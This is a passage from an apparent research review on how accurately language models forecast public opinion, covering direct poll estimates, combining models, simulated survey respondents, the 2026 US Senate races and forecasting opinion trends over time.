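| General Social Survey (US) | 21 | 7.3 | 56 | 345 |
| OpinionQA (Pew surveys, US) | 160 | 3.0 | 38 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 160 | 7.3 | 36 | 45 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 160 | 5.1 | 25 | 27 |
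| Afrobarometer | 160 | 3.5 | 16 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 160 | 5.5 | 17 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 140 | 3.5 | 12 | 13 |
| New polls, US | 149 | 4.6 | 44 | 54 |
| New polls, other countries | 101 | 7.2 | 27 | 44 |

Fable's score of 345 respondents on the General Social Survey corresponds to an error of less than 3 points. Bang and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of memorisation, and the rest of the table supports that reading. Fable was only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the African, Latin American and international surveys, and it led by 54 to 44 on new American polls. If Fable were just better at judging American opinion, its lead on the General Social Survey should have been similar, but its score there was six times Astra's. Researchers publish many papers and tables based on that survey, so its results are probably among the easiest to learn from training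 text. The survey accounts for only 21 questions, so it has little effect on the average of 23.

Accuracy also varies by region, but the raw worths exaggerate some of the differences. Equal shares were worth twice as much on the European Social Survey as on Afrobarometer, so the European questions were easier even for someone who knew nothing. Dividing a model's worth by that of equal shares roughly corrects for this, because the ratio shows how many times smaller the model's squared error was. For Fable, the ratio is 12 on new American polls, and about 6 for Europe, 5 for Africa, 4 for GlobalOpinionQA and 3 for Latin America. Fable's advantage over equal shares is therefore largest on American opinion, and the gap between Europe and Africa is smaller than their raw worths of 45 and 17 suggest.

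The figure of 49 respondents applies mainly to polls about politics in the weeks around one American election, because most of the new questions were of that kind. The study has no new polls from Africa, Asia or Latin America, so the only evidence for those regions comes from the older surveys. There, a forecast is about as accurate as a poll of 13 to 17 people, which means a typical error of 12 to 14 points on a question that splits 60/40. The true error could be larger, since the model may have seen some of those survey results in training.

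### Why a second model adds so little

Bang and colleagues found that combining the forecasts of all sixteen models added little to the best single model. With the best possible weights, the combination was worth 25 respondents on the older surveys and 50 on the new polls, compared with 23 and 49 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been worth 207 and 331 respondents, the sum of what the models were worth individually.

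The researchers also tested all 120 pairs of models. Adding a second model to a stronger one raised its worth by a median of 2.7% on the older surveys and 1.7% on the new polls. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the weights using the same questions they scored. Running the same model twice and averaging the answers raises its worth by 1% to 3%, so a typical second model adds no more than a second run.

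Averaging the models' forecasts helps so little because the models make the same mistakes. A weaker model tends to make most of a stronger model's errors and add some of its own. Averaging removes the errors unique to one model but leaves the shared ones. The researchers used this overlap to calculate a limit on how much averaging can help. On the older surveys, the shared part of any two models' errors was at least 75% of the best model's squared error. No weighted average of these models can have a squared error below that 75%, so it can't be worth more than 23.2/0.75, or about 31 respondents. For the new polls, the shared part was at least 86% and the limit is 57 respondents. The limit also holds for any future model whose errors overlap as much with the others'.

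Combining models from different companies helps slightly more. Combining GPT and Claude models of similar strength produced gains of 5% to 15%. Bang and colleagues suggest these gains are still small because, without web search, all the models draw on much the same public record and lack the same information.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. The squared distance between the forecasts of the two strongest models was 0.011 on average, while their squared distances from the true result were 0.028 and 0.031. If their errors had been unrelated, the squared distance between the forecasts would have been about 0.059, the sum of the other two. When Fable missed a share by more than 5 points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Adjusting the two models' weights according to how far apart their forecasts were worked no better than keeping the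 weights fixed.

### What a real answer adds

When a model makes similar errors on related questions, a pollster can use the known result for one to correct the forecast for another. Suppose a survey asks whether people have a favourable view of each of two senators, and a model forecasts 45% for the first and 40% for the second. The pollster already knows that the real figure for the second is 46%, so the model was 6 points too low. If the model tends to err in the same way on both, adding 6 points to the first forecast, for a total of 51%, should bring it closer to the truth. This removes the error the two forecasts share, but also introduces any error specific to the second.

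Bang and colleagues compare this correction with averaging the forecasts of two models. Let ρ be the correlation between two errors of equal average size, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. These errors come from two models answering the same question in the case of averaging, and from one model answering two related questions in the case of the correction.

- Averaging two models multiplies the squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, and so multiplies the worth by 2/(1 + ρ).
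- Correcting with a known answer multiplies the squared error by 2(1 − ρ), and so multiplies the worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | Second model multiplies worth by | Known answer multiplies worth by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 5 |

When errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging in a second model's forecast raises the value of a forecast from 25 respondents to 28. Correcting the forecast by the model's error on a question with a known answer raises it to about 62. On a question that splits 60/40, the typical error falls from 9.8 points to 9.3 with the second model and to 6.2 with the known answer. The correction makes the forecast less accurate if the correlation is below 0.5, so the known answer has to come from a question on which the model makes similar errors.

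A pollster can put real results in the prompt and let the model adjust, rather than do this subtraction by hand. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from five reports of the weekly poll that YouGov conducts for *The Economist*. They randomly split each report's questions in half, showed the model the published results for one half, and asked it to forecast the other. Fable's forecasts were worth 31 respondents without any results in the prompt, 38.5 with three, 45 with ten, and 50.5 with half the survey, which was 29 questions on average. Adding the forecasts of twelve other models instead raised the value from 31 to under 33.

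The obvious explanation is that the results bring the model up to date, but the researchers found that this was only a small part of it. They gave six models 29 real results from different places and compared the worths on 206 questions. These are the four strongest:

| Model | No results | Other pollsters, same week | Same poll, week before | Same survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 54 |
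| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 23 | 27 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 27 | 27 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 29 | 38 |

Another pollster's results from the same week hardly helped. This also suggests that outdated knowledge wasn't the main reason for the models' errors, even though some of the GPT models forecast polls taken more than a year after their training cutoffs.

The benefit depends heavily on whether the pollster has asked something very similar. Much of the gain came from batteries, which are sets of questions with the same wording about different things, like the two senators above. For 61 of the 246 questions, the prompt happened to include another item from the same battery. Fable's worth on these rose from 23 to 125. The simple correction would need a correlation of about 0.9 to produce that increase. On the other 185 questions, worth rose by 28% to 41% for the four models that gained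 most and by 2% to 19% for the other nine. A 28% increase in worth reduces the typical miss by only about 12%, for example from 9 points to 8.

Two halves of the same survey also share the same respondents. If YouGov's sample one week leaned a little too far towards one party, the results in the prompt would reveal that lean, and the model could reproduce it in its forecasts, scoring better without knowing any more about public opinion. This can't be a large part of the gain, since a sample of 1,400 or more has a sampling error of little over a point, while the forecasts typically miss by 7 to 10. But the scores do measure how well a model predicts a particular survey, including its quirks.

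The improvement depends partly on the language model. When Bang and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method on only the wording of the questions and the real results, its forecasts were worth 9 respondents. When they gave the method Fable's forecasts to correct, it reached 34. Fable itself, with the same results in its prompt, reached 54 on that split of the questions. Fable seems to be better than the correction methods they tried at working out how a known result bears on a new question.

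These findings also held on the two November reports that the researchers had kept back. Showing the models half of the survey multiplied each one's worth, measured in respondents, by 1.5 to 2.5. On the 53 questions that no earlier report had included, the multiplier was smaller, at 1.0 to 1.7. Combining all eleven models again added almost nothing, with the combination worth 34 respondents and the best single model worth 33.

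### Adding a forecast to real interviews

A pollster pools a forecast with real interviews by taking a weighted average. If 58% of 100 people say yes, and a forecast of 50% is given the weight of 25 respondents, the combined estimate is (100 × 58 + 25 × 50)/125, or 56.4%.

Nobody knows how many respondents a forecast is worth on a new survey, so Bang and colleagues used six of the older survey programmes to estimate the weights for a combination of models, then applied them to the seventh. Adding the combined forecast to 5 real interviews was as accurate as interviewing 29 people. With 20 interviews it was equivalent to 43, and with 100 it was equivalent to 123. The weight given to the forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. Counting the forecast as up to twice as many respondents as it is worth still improves on the interviews alone, and counting it as three times as many raises the squared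 error by at most 12.5% compared with the interviews alone.

Forecasts mainly help people with very small samples, because the benefit shrinks quickly as the sample grows. On a 60/40 question, the forecast reduces the typical error from 11 points to 7.5 for a poll of 20 people, and from 4.9 to 4.4 for a poll of 100. For a poll of 1,000, a forecast worth 49 respondents changes the error by less than a tenth of a point.

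For a budget of 50 interviews per question, the researchers found that asking every question works better than asking only half and letting the model fill in the rest from the answers. Fable's forecasts are equivalent to 31 respondents per question, so pooling them with 50 interviews on every question gives the equivalent of 81. With 100 interviews on half of the questions, that half gets the equivalent of 131 respondents. The other half gets only about 50, even though Fable's forecasts improve when it is given the 100 real answers to each question that was asked. The average squared error across the whole survey is then the same as with 72 respondents on every question. If a questionnaire has to be shortened anyway, it's better to keep one item from each battery and cover as many topics as possible.

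The study treats published poll results as true public opinion. For the 250 new polls, the researchers did not subtract sampling error, which makes the models look slightly worse than they are. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, the correction would raise Fable's score from 49 to about 52. Differences between pollsters' methods create a larger uncertainty because they sometimes shift results by several points. A forecast could therefore be closer to real opinion than the published poll and still be counted as wrong.

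### Forecasts with web search

None of the sixteen models could search the web. Bang and colleagues say that models with search might exceed the ceiling they calculated, because search could supply information that all sixteen lack. The evidence on this is limited, and much of it concerns models several generations old.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined forecasts made during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The data came from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put the same questions to about a dozen systems almost every day, some with web search and some without. In one question, the systems had to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable view of each candidate. Parikh and colleagues compared these predictions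 with five national polls taken between late July and late October.

All nine systems that gave usable percentages for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability on average. The median forecast was that about 60% of voters viewed her favourably, 10 to 15 points above the average of the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both put the figure above 80%. The forecasts for Donald Trump were closer, too high for some polls and too low for others. Systems with search changed their answers more often, but they weren't consistently more accurate than the same models without it. One of the two most accurate systems for Harris was a version of Gemini with search, but its counterpart without search refused to answer, so we can't tell whether search made it more accurate.

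Part of the mismatch arises because the prompt asked about people voting in November, while most of the polls covered all adults or all registered voters weeks or months earlier. That difference could explain a few points but not 30. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included far more text about how the public saw Trump, after a decade of coverage, than about how it saw Harris as a presidential candidate.

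*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study* also contains a method that could help to find the source of such an error. It treats a model's forecast for all voters as a mixture of its forecasts for Harris, Trump and Biden voters, and finds the proportions that fit best. These proportions are the vote shares implied by the model's forecasts. A model might overrate Harris because its implied share of Harris voters is too high, or because its forecast of Trump voters' opinions of her is wrong.

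In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) at Verasight told a model to do "deep research" on the topic of a question and estimate the national percentages. They then shifted the answers from a panel of simulated respondents halfway towards that estimate. This made the results more accurate, especially on difficult questions about recent events, whereas feeding live news into the simulation did not help. The contrast suggests that search is more useful to a model that estimates the whole population at once than to one that simulates individual respondents, but the improvement is only weak evidence of how accurate the direct estimate was by itself. The surveys used for scoring dated from May 2025 to March 2026, so the research may also have found published polls on the same subjects. A pollster could reasonably use those polls, but that is closer to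 looking up a result than to forecasting one.

Search can also turn up polls that never took place. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. It had been releasing polls since June, and *The New York Times* and other major aggregators had picked up its numbers. Innovating for the Public Good was monitoring how seven AI platforms answered voters' questions about 63 midterm races. Its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), says the fake pollster appeared in answers about 15 of them. A forecasting model with search would have found the same numbers, apparently endorsed by the aggregators, and a benchmark that collected every published poll would have scored models against them.

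## Simulated respondents tested on new questions and the 2026 elections

Companies that sell AI-generated surveys commonly use simulated respondents, even though these were usually less accurate than direct estimates in the backtests. Since August 2025, Verasight has published a series of tests of this method, several of them on questions too recent to be in the models' training data.

Verasight has a financial interest in these results, because cheap and accurate simulations would threaten its business of surveying real people. That business includes supplying interviews to the Voter Poll, which the major American news networks used on election night in 2026. However, Verasight's reports include the prompts and many of the individual errors, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

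### Described people and unfamiliar questions

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, tested the simplest version of simulated respondents. Verasight had polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. Morris described each of them in a few sentences covering age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, then asked several OpenAI models for the answer that person would most likely give. The best model, GPT-4o mini, missed by about 4 points on average, and the worst by 23. GPT-4o mini put Donald Trump's job approval at 39%, compared with 42% in the real poll.

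He also included a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes, a debate that had started after the model's training.

| Answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation predicted the wrong leading answer and missed by 21 points on average, compared with 6 points for a guess that gave each option a third.

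Gong and colleagues found that less common answers disappear when a model returns each person's most likely answer, which is probably why "don't know" is missing.

Telling the model more about each person didn't reliably help. In Verasight's *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, the researchers switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added each respondent's voting record and one of their real opinions. Accuracy improved on some questions and fell on others, and the simulation's estimate of opinion on immigration was off by 11.3 points. Morris had earlier given GPT-4o mini the profiles and real answers of 50 people, which raised its error from 4 points to 6. Real answers helped the newer models that Bang and colleagues tested, but those models were estimating the opinions of whole populations.

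*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. In December 2025, Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which Verasight put to 2,000 adults. GPT-5.2 was then given a description of each respondent and answered the questions as that person. The model had almost certainly finished training before any of the adults answered.

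GPT-5.2's simulation was off by an average of 14.5 points per option on 52 single-answer questions. With about six options per question, those errors put about 43% of answers in the wrong option (a total variation distance of 0.43). Guessing an equal share for every option gave a smaller distance in two of the backtests, so GPT-5.2 may have done no better here than that guess would have, though the backtests used different questions.

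The average error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4 points. The simulation missed by only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, but by 30 points on people's own experience of inadequate medical care and 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. Each description included the person's party and 2024 vote, which are much more useful for predicting how someone sees the protests than how a doctor has treated them.

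Morris and Leff excluded questions that let people choose several answers from the average because the simulated respondents did so badly on them. The simulated respondents never picked 24 of the 77 options on these questions, including one that 40% of real respondents chose.

### How THESEUS builds a poll

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues published results from THESEUS, a five-step simulated poll that they tried to make as strong as possible.

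1. **Draw the people.** The researchers took 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau. Each simulated person gets a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location, along with facts about the local area, such as how it voted in 2020.
2. **Fill in their politics.** Census records contain no political opinions. The researchers fitted regressions to about 15,000 Verasight interviews from May 2025 to March 2026 and used them to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits.
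3. **Ask for probabilities.** GPT-5.4 received each profile as the record of a background interview. It answered 16 questions as that person, stating a probability for every option instead of choosing one. A simulated person might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.
4. **Pull the answers towards a direct estimate.** This step is optional. The researchers shift everyone's probabilities until the national figure is halfway to the model's own researched estimate.
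5. **Weight and add up.** The researchers weighted the simulated people to match the census on demographics and the 15,000 interviews on political attitudes.

The shift in the fourth step adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose three people have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, which average 50%, and the direct estimate is 40%. To bring the average down to 45%, halfway between the two, the shift moves them to about 86%, 41% and 7%. The person at 50% moves most, and nobody can go below 0% or above 100%.

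Stating probabilities solves the problem of the missing "don't know", because each simulated respondent can assign it a few percentage points. But part of the forecast came from pollsters who had already run the surveys. The prompt set the share of "don't know" at 2–5% for questions about the president and 18–35% for obscure policies, and it listed budget trade-offs, deportation and statehood for Washington, DC among the topics that many people have never considered.

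### What it got right and wrong

Morris and colleagues compared THESEUS with the real answers of the same 15,000 people. GPT-5.4 never saw those answers, but the second and fifth steps gave the simulated population roughly the right mix of Democrats and Republicans. A forecaster without those interviews would need another source for that mix. Verasight puts the cost of the interviews at $65,000 to $70,000.

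The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance as a percentage.

| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Answers in the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Voting for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
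| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Whether military operations in Iran are worth the money | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |

On the last two questions, THESEUS was nearly as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to these questions. Once the simulated population has the right political mix, an accurate estimate requires little more than having Republicans approve of Trump and Democrats disapprove. Pollsters also ask these questions constantly, so anyone could get a similar figure by looking up a recent poll.

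The strike on Venezuela took place on 3 January 2026, after GPT-5.4's training. The question explained what had happened, but the model had no information on how much of the news coverage respondents had seen, and their party was little help in predicting that. The budget question was hard because respondents had to choose between combinations of tax cuts, spending cuts and debt that few would have thought about.

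Averaged over all 16 questions, THESEUS put about 14% of answers in the wrong option. That is far less than the 43% in the January test, though most of these questions were about politics, where simulation works best. Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same error (14.2%) when it estimated the results of Pew's 2019 economic questions directly, without using interviews. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and Claude may have seen Pew's results in training, but it gives no sign that simulating a population person by person produces better national percentages than asking a model for them directly.

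### Why 5,000 simulated people are no better than 500

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut sampling error by about two thirds.

The squared error of a simulated poll has two parts:

squared error = (model's error)² + s²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the forecasts for individual people, and n is the number of simulated people. Only the second part, s²/n, shrinks as n grows. Suppose the model's own error is 6.7 points and s is 30 points. With 500 people, the second part is 30²/500, or 1.8, and the total error is √(44.9 + 1.8), or 6.8 points. With 5,000 people, the total is 6.7 points. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how simulating ten times as many people can make so little difference.

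A pollster learns something new from each real respondent, but simulated respondents all get their opinions from the same model. If that model overestimates how closely Americans followed the Venezuela strike, it will make the same error for the 5,000th respondent as for the first.

The error could also come from the attitudes that the researchers filled in. Morris and colleagues found that these differed from the real distributions by about 3.6 points. They subtracted this from 6.6 and attributed the remaining 3 points to the language model, which probably understates the model's error. The 3.6 points are an error in party, ideology and similar traits, and the weighting in the last step largely corrects it. Errors from separate sources also don't normally add up by simple addition. If the two errors were independent and their squares summed to the square of the total, the model's part would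 be about 5.5 points.

Having GPT-5.4 reason through each profile before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, the largest gain from any change tested. Reasoning made almost no difference to direct estimates in the backtests. It may matter more in simulation because the model has to keep track of one person's traits over 16 questions. Giving the model current news made most answers worse, because it treated the news summary as a guide to how everyone should answer, and the simulated people became too alike. Combining GPT with Claude left the error essentially unchanged, and combining models also added little to direct forecasts.

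### Fourteen Senate races

THESEUS was only partly a test on unseen results, since some of its surveys dated from the spring of 2025. Leakage was impossible in the next test, because Verasight recorded simulated results for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the elections of November 2026. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 people from a table of 21 million combinations of traits, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol estimated each person's probability of voting for each candidate.

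Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts with polling averages from the same day. Both sets of errors are for the margin between the two main parties and use preliminary returns from 5 November. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
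| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error without that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did better on every measure, but not by much. Much of the gap comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans, and without it the two methods are within a point of each other. Fourteen races on a single night are limited evidence, because the same national swing affects all of them. In another year the lean could favor Democrats.

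The errors were largest among young people, independents who lean to neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. This may be because fitting the population to the 2024 result tied the forecast too closely to that year's electorate. A model that relies mainly on people's party and past vote would then underestimate how far these groups had moved.

A miss of 8.3 points in the margin is a miss of only about 4 points in each party's share. In a nearly even race, a random poll of about 145 people would be as accurate, and one of about 240 would match the polling averages. The best direct forecasts of new polls were only as accurate as a poll of 49 people, but a new survey question may have no history, whereas a state's past results help predict its next election. Verasight's figures don't include a simple baseline for comparison, such as each state's 2024 result moved by the national swing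 in the polls. If that baseline had also missed by 8 points, the language model would not have improved on it.

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, built a more elaborate simulation for the House elections and erred in the opposite direction. They gave their simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The voters went through separate stages of recall and judgment before answering, based on a psychological theory of how people respond to surveys. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A version with only demographic traits was less favourable to Democrats, so the additions moved the forecast in the right direction but much too far.

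The polling average is an imperfect benchmark. According to Verasight, which was promoting its own more accurate polls, the final averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points. If they leaned towards Republicans, as the Senate polls did, the simulation was less than 10 points off. One simulation leaned right and the other left, so a pollster couldn't fix both with a standard correction for language models' political bias.

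Along with the Senate races, Verasight forecast the results of several questions in the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, the latest edition of the large survey that Gong and colleagues used. These questions should test opinion forecasting better than the Senate races do, since an election result also depends on who turns out. Nobody outside the survey team can score the forecasts yet, because the study was still unpublished on 18 November. The 2024 edition came out in April 2025, so the 2026 edition may not appear until the spring of 2027.

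### Whether simulations can replace polls

Pew Research Center's findings were similar to Verasight's. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave AI models profiles of people and compared the models' answers with high-quality opinion polls. They tested timely and topical questions separately and checked how the results varied between models. They concluded that these "digital twins" estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter called *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that the simulations made some answers look nearly universal when they weren't, a problem GPT-4o mini also had in the backtests.

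Pew, whose main work is interviewing people, also has a stake in the question. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, promises that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of Pew's survey methods, gave the reason in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026): "Polling is fundamentally about humans". According to Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Axios had to correct an article that presented a company's simulated results as a poll of American adults.

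Even so, investors have put plenty of money into simulated respondents. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of the personal details that simulated respondents need, cites a report that the start-up Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Gallup has also started researching the technology, according to Morris and colleagues. Buyers are attracted by the speed and price. StatSocial, in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026), advertises results in under two hours with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 6 for ordinary online panels. Such an average depends heavily on which questions are included. For example, THESEUS would have an average error of 3.4 points if only its five best questions were counted.

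Academic research offers a better case for simulation. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had a model play thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, and its answers matched their real votes in elections between 2012 and 2020 90% of the time. Verasight cites this result along with later work by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated answers vary too little and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Bang and colleagues point to evidence that models can predict the average effects of experiments and that further training on survey data makes simulations more faithful.

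Morris and colleagues argue that a company would have to run original surveys to get training data for new events, which would bring back the cost that simulation was supposed to save. They regard simulated answers as predictions, which can only be as good as the model behind them, whereas a poll measures opinion. Polls also have serious errors, as the Senate averages show, but a pollster can detect a change in opinion that no model has data on.

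Simulation could still be useful before or alongside a poll. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests using it to try out question wording, compare broad groups and find ideas to test on real people. Bang and colleagues cite methods that use interviews to correct a model's estimates. Suppose a simulation of 5,000 people estimates that 59% support a policy. The pollster interviews 200 of those people and finds that 45% support it, but the simulation's estimate for those 200 was 57%. The simulation was 12 points too high, so the pollster subtracts 12 points from 59% to get 47%.

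This helps more when the simulation can tell supporters from opponents. If ρ is the correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers, n interviews combined with the simulation give about as much precision as n/(1 − ρ²) interviews without it, provided the simulated sample is very large and the pollster scales the correction well. At a correlation of 0.7, 200 interviews are equivalent to about 390. At 0.3 they are equivalent to only about 220, and several of the studies that Bang and colleagues cite found that described personas explain little of the variation between individuals.

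## Forecasts of how opinion changes over time

When a pollster repeats a question, the hardest baseline to beat is a forecast that the result will be the same as last time, which forecasters call persistence. To do much better, a language model has to predict at least some of the change.

### Copying the last result

In the weekly polls that Bang and colleagues used, 44 questions appeared more than once within five weeks. The researchers tried to predict each question's latest result, and the persistence forecast was the previous result, from 4 to 33 days earlier. The last column of the table converts worth into the typical miss on a question that splits 60/40.

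| Forecast | Worth in respondents | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest GPT or Claude model, without the earlier result | 18 | 11.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, without the earlier result | 86 | 5.3 |
| The earlier result, copied | 286 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, shown the earlier result | 261 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, shown the earlier result | 390 | 2.5 |

Copying the previous result was worth more than three times as many respondents as the best unaided forecast, even though these questions were easy for the models. On a slightly smaller set of recurring questions, Fable's forecasts were worth 75 respondents, compared with 28 on questions asked only once. A test made up of regular tracking questions therefore makes a model look good even though its forecasts are much less accurate than copying the previous result.

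Averaging a model's forecast with the earlier result hardly helped either. If the two had unrelated errors, Fable's 86 respondents and the earlier poll's 286 would add up to 372, but the best average of the earlier result with any model reached only 288. So where a model's forecast differed from the earlier result, the difference was almost no help in predicting which way opinion would move next.

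Bang and colleagues also gave six models the earlier result and its date. The models changed that result by only 0.7 to 1.1 points on average. Fable's forecasts were then worth 1.36 times as much as copying the earlier result (95% interval 1.04 to 2.03), while the other five models did not beat copying by more than the margin of error. Fable's gain may come from correcting sampling error in the earlier poll rather than from foresight, since a model can improve on copying by moving an unusual figure towards a more typical one. With 1,400 respondents, about the size of the smallest of these polls, sampling error would account for a fifth of the squared gap between one result and the next, and weighting would increase that share.

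Forecasts that assume opinion hasn't changed become less accurate as the gap between surveys grows. Using the General Social Survey's 2016 and 2018 results to predict those of 2021 and 2022 was as accurate as surveying 75 respondents, and adding a model's forecast raised this to between 85 and 171. This suggests language models could help over longer gaps, but Fable may have memorised some of these results.

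### Similar forecasts for different years

Models have trouble estimating even changes that have already happened. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey had asked the same question in the same country in two different years, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, gave a direct estimate for each year separately. For each model, the study left out the quarter of questions and countries where its knowledge was weakest.

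Some of the changes were very large. For example, the share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% to 39% between 1996 and 2018. A model that accounted for such a change would give clearly different forecasts for the two years, each close to that year's result. The models did this in only 9–15% of the cases where opinion had moved noticeably. In 80–87% of those cases, both forecasts were closer to one year's result than to the other's. Depending on the model, the two forecasts were identical in 10–56% of the pairs.

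When the two forecasts did differ, the difference was usually smaller than the real change in opinion, and the larger the real change, the smaller the fraction of it the models predicted. The models predicted the direction of large changes better than their size, though their accuracy on direction varied by topic. They got the direction right for 82–94% of large changes on family and life priorities, but for only about half of those on democracy and social inequality. They also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the cases where opinion had barely moved.

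Naming the year in the prompt improved 20–44% of the forecasts but made a similar share worse. Forecasts made without a year were closest to the newest survey less than half the time, so leaving it out doesn't reliably give current opinion either. A forecaster who wants a figure for this year should therefore give the model the latest known result as well as the year.

All these surveys are older than the models, so the models could have learned about the changes from text written after the surveys. Forecasting a change that hasn't happened yet should be harder. On the other hand, Saha and colleagues didn't give the models any earlier results, which a real forecaster would normally provide.

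### Continuing a trend

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, did show them. His prompts listed past results of a General Social Survey question by year, stopped at a chosen year, and requested a single percentage for a later one. For the strictest test, he used a model whose training cutoff came before the target survey's fieldwork. He compared the models with four statistical baselines:

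- the last value, which is persistence;
- a straight line through the past results;
- ARIMA, which in the version he used predicts the next change from the previous one;
- exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend and gives recent results more weight.

In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old OpenAI model, predicted the 2024 results of 16 survey questions from data ending in 2010. It missed by 6.4 points on average, while repeating the 2010 figure missed by 9.2. Ghenis also reports that language models beat the other three baselines by a factor of 2.2 on historical data, though some of those survey results may have been in the models' training text.

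The 16 questions are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Ghenis says the model got the direction of change right on 15, although his table marks two as wrong. The table tracks the share of people giving the more liberal or trusting answer to each question. That share rose on 13 questions, so always predicting a rise would have done nearly as well. On 14 questions, the model also predicted a change of only 2 or 3 points from the 2010 figure.

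A 2010 figure is also too easy a baseline to beat, because the 2018 results were public before the model's cutoff in September 2021. Ghenis gives 2018 figures for five of the 16 questions. Repeating them would have missed the 2024 results by 4.6 points on average, while the model missed by 9.8. This comparison is unfair to the model, whose prompt ended in 2010, but a pollster would have used the 2018 results.

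In the strictest test, GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023, predicted the share of Americans who would say in 2024 that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all". The prompt included earlier survey results, from 11% in 1973 to 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69%, but the survey found 55%.

Both of the simplest baselines would have been closer than GPT-4o's forecast. Repeating the 2021 result would have missed by 7 points, and a straight line through the six figures in the prompt gives 61%, which would have missed by 6. The share had risen by about 1.8 points a year since 2010, and at that rate it would have reached 67% or 68% by 2024. GPT-4o apparently continued the recent trend and added a little more. It also overestimated support for legal marijuana, forecasting 73% when the actual figure was 68.5%.

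GPT-4o was far too confident as well. Its 90% intervals, 66% to 72% for same-sex relations and 70% to 76% for marijuana, both missed the true result. Ghenis found that 90% intervals contained the true result only about 40–50% of the time, for both language models and statistical baselines. When he instead had GPT-4o forecast 17 questions by stating several points of the likely range, its 80% intervals contained the true result 59% of the time. Widening the ranges by 21% gave the best scores, but he chose that figure using the same 2024 results.

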